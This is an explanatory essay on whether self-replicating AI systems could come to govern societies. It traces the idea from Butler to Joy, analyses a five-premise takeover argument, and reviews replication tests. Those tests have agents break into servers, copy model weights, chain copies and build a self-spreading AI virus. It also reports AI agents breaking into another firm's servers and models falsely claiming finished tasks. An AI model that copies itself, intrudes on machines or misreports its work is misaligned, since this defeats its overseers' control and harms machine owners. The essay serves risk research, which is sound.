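# Could self-replicating AI systems come to govern human societies?

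## What the worry is and where it came from

Some researchers worry that AI systems that can copy themselves and run without human help could multiply faster than people remove them and end up controlling what governments, firms and other institutions decide. An AI system self-replicates when it produces a working, running copy of itself without human help. Governing here means determining in practice what an institution does, whoever holds office. Either can happen without the other. A computer worm copies itself but doesn't govern anything, and a bank's credit-scoring software can determine the outcome of thousands of loan applications without copying itself.

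For most of its history, the question interested mainly novelists and a few scientists. It has become much more practical since the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another firm's servers.

### What an AI system consists of

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted step by step during training. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Copying the file reproduces the model exactly, which is very different from anything in biology.

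Hardware is the harder part of self-replication. A model's weights do nothing without compute, which means processing hardware and time on it. Large models need specialised chips, which cost money, use power and belong to somebody.

A model on its own can only produce text, so it has no way to move a file. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can plan and act over many steps. It needs these abilities to copy a model to another machine and start it there, which takes many steps.

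Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that they cannot recall. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. These models matter to the worry about runaway copies because nobody has to steal one to run it beyond its developer's reach.

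### From Butler's letter to Joy's essay

The idea that machines could reproduce is older than the fear that they might come to rule people. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the subject, traces the idea to the late 1600s, when Descartes' view of animals as machines set off a debate over whether a machine could reproduce. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) dates the discussion of self-reproducing, evolving machines and their implications for humanity to the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

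Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate then farming sheep in New Zealand, was the first to state the fear fully, in a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, was published on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler observed that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

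Butler thought machines could come to rule people without being able to reproduce on their own. He expected people to go on feeding them, repairing them and building their young, and he thought the machines would treat people kindly because they depended on this work, as farmers look after their stock. The machines would gain supremacy because people were becoming more subservient to them every day, and more workers were spending their lives tending them. Butler thought machines with "reproductive organs" of their own were a remote prospect, but that human interest lay in that direction. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun.

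It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a later chapter of the same history, reports that commentators disagree even on whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. He also kept changing his mind. In 1865 he described machines as extensions of the human body. By 1872, in his novel *Erewhon*, he described them as parasites and gave an economic explanation for their spread, arguing that people put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it pays. He also dropped the assumption that a machine must copy itself whole, since machines of many kinds could reproduce collectively, each making parts of others.

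Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, added selection, the process by which variants that last longer or copy themselves more become more common. In a paper for a Cambridge debating club, he described a machine that might make others like itself, with small accidental variations. The machines best at supplying themselves with fuel would run longest, so natural selection would act on machines as it does on animals. Hardly anyone noticed the paper, because it wasn't published until 1994. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, reached a far larger audience. As Taylor and Dorin recount it, the play's climax is a struggle over the written formula for making more robots, which is all that the people in a besieged factory have left to bargain with. Model weights are a similar kind of formula, but a file is much easier to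 copy than a manuscript in a safe.

Alan Turing reached the same conclusion by reasoning about intelligence. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a 1951 talk for BBC radio, he supposed that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for how this would happen. In another broadcast that year he said that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought humans would still feel humbled as a species. Scholars still argue over how much of this was a joke. Turing's reasoning did not involve machines copying themselves, although his contemporary John von Neumann was working out a theory of self-reproducing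 machines in the same years.

The argument of *March of the Machines* (1997) also does not depend on copying. In this book, Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, gave the worry its popular form. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), a newspaper article published the day after the book, argues that people dominate the earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, that machines will become more intelligent, and that machines will therefore become dominant. Warwick rejected the objection that one can always switch a machine off. He answered that a country whose defences ran on machines would leave itself exposed by switching them off, and that nobody can switch off the internet because everyone depends on it. Butler had described the same servitude to steam engines. The publisher's blurb said that robots with the brain power of cats were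 only five years away, which is a good reason to distrust dates in this literature but does not refute the argument.

*In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition, offers a better objection. Andrew took the warning seriously but thought Warwick was wrong to compare the human brain, whose growth is limited, with machines that can expand indefinitely. He argued that the relevant comparison is between a breakaway faction of machines and people who have loyal machines working with them, which made a takeover look rather less likely. The objection still holds if the loyal machines are about as capable as the others and really are loyal.

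Self-replication became central to the worry with Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (*Wired*, April 2000). Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic "nanobots" shared a danger that earlier technologies lacked, because they could copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He also expected that people would need only knowledge to use the new technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely protected information. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether, as the United States had given up developing biological weapons.

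Much of the press focused instead on an extract that Joy quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on it. But the extract bears directly on the question of governing. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until the whole system was too complicated for people to run and "turning them off would amount to suicide". His scenario doesn't involve machines copying themselves or seizing power, or people knowingly handing power over.

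The present worry is about software that replicates on networks, a case that Joy's essay set aside. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years, and he judged that replication there could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. Only physical replicators frightened him. His judgment is less reassuring now. A worm of that period repeated fixed instructions, while an AI agent can plan, write programs and correspond with people, and institutions now do far more of their work through computers that such an agent could reach. Still, Joy's fear of physical replicators applies only partly to AI. He imagined nanobots that would build their successors out of whatever matter lay around them, but a copied model needs compute, and the compute has an owner who pays for it and can turn it off.

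By 2017 the subject was respectable enough that a conference of AI researchers singled out self-replicating systems for strict control in its guidelines, the Asilomar principles.

### The argument in five premises

The older texts mix several claims together, and a reader who accepts one of them can easily come away feeling that he has accepted the lot. Laid out separately, the argument has five premises:

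1. AI systems can make working copies of themselves.
2. Some systems would spread or seek power, either though nobody asked them to or because someone did.
3. The copies could sustain themselves and multiply.
4. They could gain control over institutions.
5. People could not take that control back.

The conclusion follows only if all of these conditions hold. If no system ever tries to spread, the ability to copy is never used. If the copies cannot pay for compute or get it some other way, they stop running. If they never gain a hold on any institution, they are a nuisance, perhaps an expensive one, of the kind Joy had in mind when he wrote about networks. And if people can take back control, the crisis is temporary.

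Several of the premises concern what systems could do. Putting a probability on the conclusion requires a much stronger claim, that they will do it by a given year. Even if a laboratory test shows that a system can copy itself, it cannot show that one ever will outside the laboratory, let alone that the copies would last.

The best-known argument of this kind is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Its first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) gives scientific research, political strategy, engineering and persuasion as examples. The later premises are that misaligned systems, which have aims their makers did not intend, will be built and will seek power on such a scale that humanity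 permanently loses its own. Self-replication is not one of the premises. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, but acknowledges that these are "subjective probabilities" for "imprecisely operationalized claims".

### What happens when one multiplies the premises

In every possible future where all five premises hold, premise 3 holds. There may also be futures where premise 3 holds and another one fails. So the five together can be no more probable than premise 3 alone, and the same goes for each of the others:

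P(all five) ≤ the smallest of P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4), P(5)

The whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely premise, however the premises are connected. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance to the claim that copies could keep themselves going must give the whole chain 5 percent or less, even if AI systems do very well on copying tests.

The ceiling is safe to use. Multiplying is riskier, because the correct product is

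P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

and people tend to leave out the word "given". Suppose that someone has no idea about any of the premises and guesses 50 percent for each. Five halves multiplied together make about 3 percent, which sounds comforting.

But suppose that all five guesses hang on one unknown, namely how capable AI systems become. With even odds, either they become very capable and each premise has a 90 percent chance, or they do not and each has a 10 percent chance. Within either of these worlds, let the premises be independent. Each premise taken alone still has a 50 percent chance overall, so the guesser has not changed a single number. The chain, however, now has a probability of

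½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

or roughly 30 percent, more than nine times the earlier figure. The gap arises because each premise that holds is also evidence that AI systems have become very capable. Once premise 1 has held, the right figure for premise 2 in this example is 82 percent rather than 50.

Links between the premises can also lower the result. For example, an early outbreak of unauthorised copies might frighten governments into tightening their hold on compute. People would then be more likely to keep or regain control in the futures where copies had begun to spread, so a guess at the probability of premise 5 that ignored this would be too high.

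The product is also only the probability of this one chain of events. AI systems could come to govern by other routes, without any system replicating itself. People could drift into dependence, as Butler and Kaczynski described, or firms could deliberately start thousands of authorised copies and let them make the decisions. If the chain has a 3 percent chance of happening, as in the earlier example, and there is a 10 percent chance of reaching the same outcome by another route if it fails, the total is about 13 percent. (All these figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.) Proof that AI systems can never copy themselves would lower the total only to 10 percent.

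## What counts as self-replication in an AI system

The argument's first premise is that AI systems can make working copies of themselves. Whether a given system does so depends on what counts as a copy and how much of the copying the system must do itself. Researchers who say they tested for self-replication may have required only a duplicate file or a second system running on a second machine.

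### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

*General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), which the mathematician John von Neumann first gave as a lecture in 1948, contains the first rigorous account of what a machine needs to build another like itself. Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir with large numbers of simple parts floating in it. He outlined a proof that the machine could assemble an exact copy of itself from about a dozen kinds of part.

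The obvious approach leads to a regress. A machine that builds from a description needs a description of itself. But if the description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution was to leave the description out of what it describes and to use it twice. His machine has three components:

- A, a constructor, which builds any machine from the floating parts when it receives a description of that machine.
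- B, a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- C, a control unit, which sets the other two to work in the right order.

Call the three together D, and write I(D) for the description of D. The self-reproducing machine E is D with its own description inserted:

D = A + B + C

E = D + I(D)

When E runs, C has A read I(D) and build a new D. C then has B copy I(D) and inserts the copy into the new D, which makes it a second E. Finally, C separates the new machine from the old one so that it can work on its own. Von Neumann pointed out that this isn't circular, because D is complete before I(D) is added, and adding I(D) doesn't change D.

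*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, explains that to reproduce, the machine must both decode the description to build a new machine and copy it undecoded to pass it on. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. He also noted that the machine can build other machines besides a copy of itself. If the description covers D and another machine F, each round of reproduction yields a new E and an F.

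### The same parts in an AI agent

In an AI agent, the description consists of the files that hold the model's weights and the supporting software that connects the model to its tools. Any computer can act as the copier, since duplicating a file doesn't require understanding its contents. The constructor is the operating system together with the programs that load the weights into a chip's memory and start the model. The agent itself acts as the control unit when it plans what to copy, where to copy it and in what order.

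For an AI agent, the reservoir of parts is compute, which strains the comparison with von Neumann's machine. His machine assembles its offspring from simple parts, while an agent's "parts" are whole computers that people have already built and switched on, with much of the constructor installed. Von Neumann warned against assuming parts this capable. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his 1949 remark that if the parts are too large, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". On this view, an agent that copies itself across a network of ready computers has solved an easy problem, and perhaps deserves no more credit for the copying than a photocopied page does.

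But genes also depend on machinery they do not contain. DNA replicates only with the help of complicated molecular machinery, just as the page needs the photocopier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) recalls that some critics took the biologist Richard Dawkins to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start copying itself, but no biologist thought so. If relying on outside machinery ruled out self-replication, genes would not count as replicators either. Unlike the page, an agent starts and directs the copying. The large parts also matter less for the present worry than they did for von Neumann, who wanted to understand how simple pieces could make up a reproducing whole. The present worry concerns a world that is already full of computers.

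### Five things that people run together

People use "self-replication" for at least five different things:

- A system copies a file.
- A system starts a running copy of itself.
- The copy can make further copies.
- The population of copies pays for its own hardware.
- A system designs a successor that differs from it.

Copying a file is the weakest candidate for self-replication in an AI system. Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By that standard, the weights of a popular open-weight model are a very successful replicator, although people do all the copying. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a set of graded tests, puts file copying at the bottom of its scale, followed by starting a new process on the same machine, copying to a neighbouring container or virtual machine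 (a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer), moving to a remote machine and spreading across a network. It counts even a local file copy as self-replication, which is hard to square with its own definition, "a functioning and running copy of itself", because a copied file does nothing until it is run. Von Neumann's self-replicating machines also have to start their offspring. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the new machine as passive until the parent has inserted its instructions and turned it on.

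The stricter standard requires a complete system that runs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines self-replication as an agent deploying its weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in "onto other machines or clusters without human supervision". The weights matter because a copy without them depends on a model running elsewhere. If that model runs on the developer's servers, the copy can work by sending it requests, but the developer can stop both the copy and the original by refusing their requests. Some of the report's own tests fall short of its definition because they used closed models such as GPT-4o, whose weights stay with OpenAI, so nothing those agents launched could have contained the model. The definition doesn't mention the agent's memory of its work so far.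 A copy without that memory would have the same abilities as the original but no record of what it had been doing.

Some philosophers of biology, including Sterelny, Smith and Dickison (1996, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), require that replication produce copies of copies. Von Neumann's machine meets this condition because the offspring is identical to the parent and floats in the same reservoir. An AI copy can be identical to its parent and still be unable to copy itself, for example if it is on a machine with no network connection or lacks the passwords its parent used. The parent then has to make every new copy itself, which keeps growth slow.

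*From Idea to Reality* points out that von Neumann's design also leaves out fuel, energy and repair. For AI copies, the equivalent omission is the cost of servers. A perfect copy can still stop running because nobody has paid for its server. To pay for its own servers, a population of copies has to earn or otherwise obtain money, and the ability to copy files doesn't guarantee that it can. It might instead take hardware without paying, but then it lasts only until the owners notice and act.

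An agent that designs a different successor is not copying itself. Von Neumann's constructor can build machines larger and more complex than itself, but only if it has a description of them, so the hard part is writing the description. In his scheme, new descriptions arise through accidental changes, most of which are fatal. An AI agent might write one deliberately, by designing and training a better model. This could matter more than copying, since each of a thousand copies is no more skilled than the original. But the successor may be unable to copy itself, and may not share its designer's aims.

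The first premise requires the system to produce, without human help, a running copy that is complete enough to work without its parent. "Without human help" means here that no person carries out any step in making that copy. An engineer who logs in to repair a failed installation has therefore helped. Building the computer years earlier doesn't count as help, because otherwise no system could qualify. Telling an agent to copy itself doesn't count either, since the agent still does all the copying. This condition differs slightly from the absence of supervision in the definition by Liu and colleagues, because an engineer can watch an agent make a copy without taking part. An agent that copies itself with its owner's permission also self-replicates.

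### Hard cases

An ordinary computer worm runs copies of itself on other machines without human help, and those copies make more. It does this without paying for hardware, since it uses other people's, and without designing successors. The only reason it doesn't count as a self-replicating AI system is that it isn't an AI system. A worm that asked an AI model for advice on what to do next would be a mixed case. The worm's code would replicate, but the model would stay where it was, and the model's owner could cut off the worm's access.

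A model has not replicated itself when a company's staff start thousands of authorised copies of it. The same is true when ordinary software starts more copies as demand rises, as happens at many firms, because the model plays no part in the process. If the firm instead lets an AI agent decide when more copies of itself are needed, and the agent starts them, this is authorised self-replication. The difference is small, and the company may end up with the same number of copies either way. Anyone who worries about how much of an institution's work AI systems do has reason to worry about both.

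Agents that launch helper agents are harder to classify. A helper is often another session of the same model on the same servers, with a narrower task. No person started it, but the agent has not copied any weights, and the helper stops when its task is done. It can launch further helpers only if it has the tools for that, and whoever pays for the parent also pays for the helper. A helper that would stop if someone shut down the parent, or that lacks the tools to do what the parent does, resembles von Neumann's by-product F more than a second E. But if an agent installs its complete system on another machine and the new system can keep running on its own, the agent has copied itself.

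An agent might also spread a smaller model that runs on cheaper and more plentiful hardware. The agent produces running copies without human help, but it does not self-replicate because they are not copies of itself. Whether the smaller model self-replicates depends on what does the later copying. If the large agent installs every copy, the smaller model is not a self-replicator, and stopping the agent stops the spread. If the smaller model can install the next copy on its own, it is a self-replicator, and shutting down the agent that launched it will not stop the spread. Neither case guarantees that the hardware gets paid for. A definition that considers only whether an agent copies itself would miss a dangerous outbreak of a smaller model launched by that agent.

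A factory that builds robots does not copy itself, because it makes robots rather than factories. If the robots go on to build a second factory, the factory and robots reproduce together, in the collective way that Butler described in *Erewhon*. Even then, they may need supplies from outside. In a NASA study in the summer of 1980, designers planned a factory for the Moon that would make more factories out of lunar soil, and they thought it might be practical to ship the computer chips from Earth. Such a factory would need human help to reproduce if people had to send chips for each new one, but with a large stock of chips already on the Moon, it could reproduce without help until the stock ran out, much like an AI agent among idle servers.

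### Why software copies are not gray goo

The best-known physical replicators are imaginary. In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, coined the term "gray goo" for runaway microscopic machines that consume living matter to copy themselves. Such a machine would have to find materials, take them apart and assemble them into a working copy. *From Idea to Reality* distinguishes this physical self-reproduction from logical self-reproduction, which happens in software and avoids those difficulties. Copying software takes only as long as moving some files and starting a program.

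Nobody has to design an AI model to be copyable. By 2004 Drexler was arguing that manufacturers had no need to build anything resembling a runaway replicator, which means they can avoid gray goo by not making it. AI developers can't prevent copying this way, because any computer that can load a model's weights can also copy them. They can only restrict who or what gets access to the file.

Software is easy to copy, but the copies depend on hardware that copying does not produce. Drexler illustrated runaway growth with a replicator in a bottle of chemicals, which multiplies until the chemicals run out. The stock of suitable chips limits AI models in the same way. Gray goo would turn its surroundings into more gray goo, but copying a model does not make more chips. People design the chips, manufacture them, supply them with power and replace them when they fail. Without that work, the copies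 would disappear along with their hardware, even if nobody tried to remove them. An agent with money could order more chips, but people would still have to make and install them. Its reproduction would then depend partly on people, as Butler thought the reproduction of steam engines did.

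## Can AI systems copy themselves? The tests and their results

Some AI systems can copy themselves when people tell them to and give them an easy target. Since late 2024, several research groups have put AI agents into closed test networks, ordered them to replicate and counted the working copies. Open-weight models, including some small enough to run on a personal computer, have succeeded many times. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the work the researchers had already done for the models.

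### Fudan University's two experiments

AI developers ran the early tests. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in April 2024, and OpenAI tested o1 in December 2024 and o3-mini in February 2025. Both companies set separate tasks that an agent must master before it can replicate, and reported that their models completed only a few of the important ones. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead had agents attempt the whole replication process.

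Their first paper, in December 2024, tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, a news report from February 2025, Llama produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. BGR's writer wasn't very alarmed, because the models had only followed orders. That is a fair point about motives (premise 2), but it doesn't count against premise 1.

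Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the test to 32 open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025). They told each agent to replicate itself onto a second device, without telling it how. The device was really a sealed-off environment on a physical server in their laboratory. A trial counted as a success only if both the model and the software around it were running on the target and answering queries.

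Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The success rate rose with size, from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion.

Ten trials per model are too few to measure success rates precisely. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each trial would fail all ten about 35 percent of the time, so some of the 21 systems that scored zero may have had the ability. A model that succeeded seven times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent.

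The set-up also removed the biggest obstacle, finding or breaking into another machine, because Pan and colleagues define self-replication as copying onto a device that the agent "has access to". Nobody was watching for intruders, and the hardware was free. The researchers had installed only basic software on the target, so the agents still had to work out what was missing and install it. They also had to work out which files they consisted of.

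Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models because an agent built on a closed model such as o1 can't make a copy that works independently of the developer's servers. They noted that even their best models ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards, and that only models averaging above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, succeeded. So o1 could probably have copied itself if it had had access to its own weights. But a closed model doesn't normally have that access, and getting the weights may be harder than everything in the Fudan test.

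### RepliBench: the same job in pieces

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, identifies four things an agent would need to do to replicate in the outside world: obtain its weights, install itself on new machines, obtain money or compute, and keep hold of the machines while evading human control. It tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent had to open an account with a cloud provider. Others required it to get weights past security measures, pass an identity check, or make a copy that could make another copy. The tests ran in a sealed-off environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

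The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of 20 when the researchers used only the hardest variants. The score was a generous one. It gives the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and for a single task with independent attempts, a 50 percent score requires a success rate of only about 7 percent per attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

Allowing ten tries is fair when a failed attempt has no consequences, as with installing software on one's own machine, but much too generous when a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

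Every model failed the identity check, which AISI based on the checks banks run on new customers. The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get weights past more realistic defences. Black, Stickland and colleagues conclude that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but were improving rapidly.

These scores may be too low. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue. AISI also expected the next generation of image generators to do much better at faking identity documents.

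According to AISI, a model that fails any of the component tasks probably can't replicate in the wild, but a model that can do each of them might still fail to string them together. The first conclusion also calls for some caution, because failing a task rules out only the ways of replicating that require it. An agent that can't pass an identity check can't easily rent servers in its own name, but it could still run on servers it had broken into.

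### Palisade's tests with a break-in

The Fudan researchers gave their agents access to the target machine, but Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, required its own agents to gain access themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results of more than 1,000 runs. The agent had to break into a second machine, install a model and its supporting software there, and get the new copy to answer requests. The table gives the results for the first target machine, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

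| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
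| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |

News reports led with the rise from 6 to 81 percent between two Anthropic models released nine months apart. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory".

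But neither Claude nor GPT copied itself in any of these runs. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights, so Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT install an open-weight Qwen model instead. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Claude can break into an easy target and set up somebody else's software, which is alarming but isn't self-replication. Some of the replication tests in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report have the same limitation, because Liu and colleagues also used closed models. Only three models in the table, all of them Qwen models, copied themselves, and the most successful did so in a third of its runs.

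Some of the success rates depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.5-122B's success rate from 19 to 7 percent and GPT-5.4's from 33 to 15 percent. Excluding refusals is right for a study of ability, but would be wrong for a forecast of what these models will do when given such an order. However, the models did not refuse reliably, and anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

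The older Claude models mostly failed after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Claude Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs but produced only 6 working copies. Most of the improvement therefore came in moving a very large file and getting an unreliable program to start. Developers want their models to do this kind of ordinary technical work well, so it is hard to see how they could avoid teaching it.

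#### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B, started the copy there and gave it a new target. It succeeded in 10 of 114 runs. A copy of that copy succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs in which it did not refuse the task. With one try per machine, an agent would spread through all three machines in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

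The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better in a test on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started the model on one machine with a single instruction and left it alone. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the third copied itself to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there.

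This answers a fair objection to the Fudan results, that a copy might be unable to copy itself again, but it gives little idea of how often a chain of copies would succeed. At the 33 percent rate from the table, three successes in a row would happen about one time in 27. In a test where the agents launched the next stage themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

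#### How easy the targets were

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy to break into. Each had one easy-to-exploit security flaw and none of the defences a real company would probably have. The machine's login details were stored where an intruder could find them, which is rare in practice. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address and told it in outline to break in, get the login details and install the copy. The agent had to find the flaw and work out the details itself.

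Above all, every target had the expensive chips the model needed, but few servers that an intruder could reach over the internet have them. Air and colleagues did not test whether the agent could find servers with both these chips and a flaw it could exploit, but they expect this step to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

The researchers have a better answer to the objection that nobody was defending the machines. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the typical large organisation takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 estimate they cite. Firms that work with AI also move large model files routinely, so a copy in progress might not look suspicious. These points give reason to doubt that defenders would always stop the copying, but they don't replace a test with defenders, which would not be hard to arrange in a closed network.

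Progress on the hard part would also be difficult to measure with this test. Claude Opus 4.6 already scores near the top of the scale, so a stronger model can't score much higher on the same targets. It would now be more useful to measure how far the rate drops on harder targets.

### Self-spreading software and television boxes

Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow have built a prototype computer virus around open-weight models. According to Jack Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 467*, the virus takes over computers and uses their graphics chips to run the model, which then works out how to reach more computers.

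The prototype's model runs on the machines that the virus has captured, so no company can cut off its access to the model. Anthropic co-founder Clark calls it "persistent" and "self-sufficient", but it depends on hardware that belongs to other people, who can reclaim it. A prototype also shows only that the parts work together, which is a much weaker result than success on machines that nobody had chosen for the purpose.

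All these systems need powerful chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) asked whether a model could replicate on cheap household devices instead. Such devices are slow, but there are a great many of them, and their security is often poor. Zhou and Freeman work in the group at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

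In one of several experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types. In another, they spread a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*, a Romanian news report, puts the price at about $55 a box. The model worked, but it ran at 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. At that speed, it would have taken about an hour to write a thousand words.

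The experiment closest to self-replication used a virtual network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had to install a smaller model on all of them. It succeeded in four of five trials and reached seven devices in the fifth. But the researchers had made the devices easy to enter by removing some of the security steps, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

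Critics objected to the title more than to the data. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes their argument that nothing replicated itself, because the experiments were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. The critics are right about the network experiment, since GLM-5.2 put a different, small model on the devices, just as Claude put a different model on them in Palisade's tests. If someone had switched GLM-5.2 off, the spread would have depended on what the small model could do alone.

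Zhou and Freeman write that models of up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. They do not claim that the small model could have carried on. Nobody has yet shown one model that is both small enough to run on such devices and capable enough to spread across them. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not demonstrated an autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

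Hardware probably explains much of the difference between this result and Palisade's, in which a 27-billion-parameter model combined the steps in a third of its runs. Palisade's model moved between servers with a powerful chip and standard software, and a cheap television box has neither.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, had a further objection. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he called the framing "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the researchers had split a model across devices. A worm on a single camera is complete, but a model split across 15 devices needs another 15 for each copy, and each device alone holds a useless fragment.

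Bailey also doubted that adaptability was new. Mirai, the worm behind a large internet outage in 2016, already ran on many kinds of devices, although people had to prepare a version for each. He thinks AI could prepare these versions instead, but did not find Anthropic's demonstration of this compelling.

One experiment went beyond what earlier worms could do. According to Banyan Hill, Zhou and Freeman had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, with each new instance inheriting notes on what its predecessors had tried. The success rate began at 45 percent and rose to between 61 and 84 percent after several generations. The weights never changed, so the improvement came entirely from the notes, which would make them worth copying along with the model.

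Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's present level by the end of 2026, and that small models able to copy their own weights from device to device may be possible soon after. GLM-5.2 has succeeded only in a simplified test, so small models could match it and still be unable to compromise a device such as a smart oven on their own.

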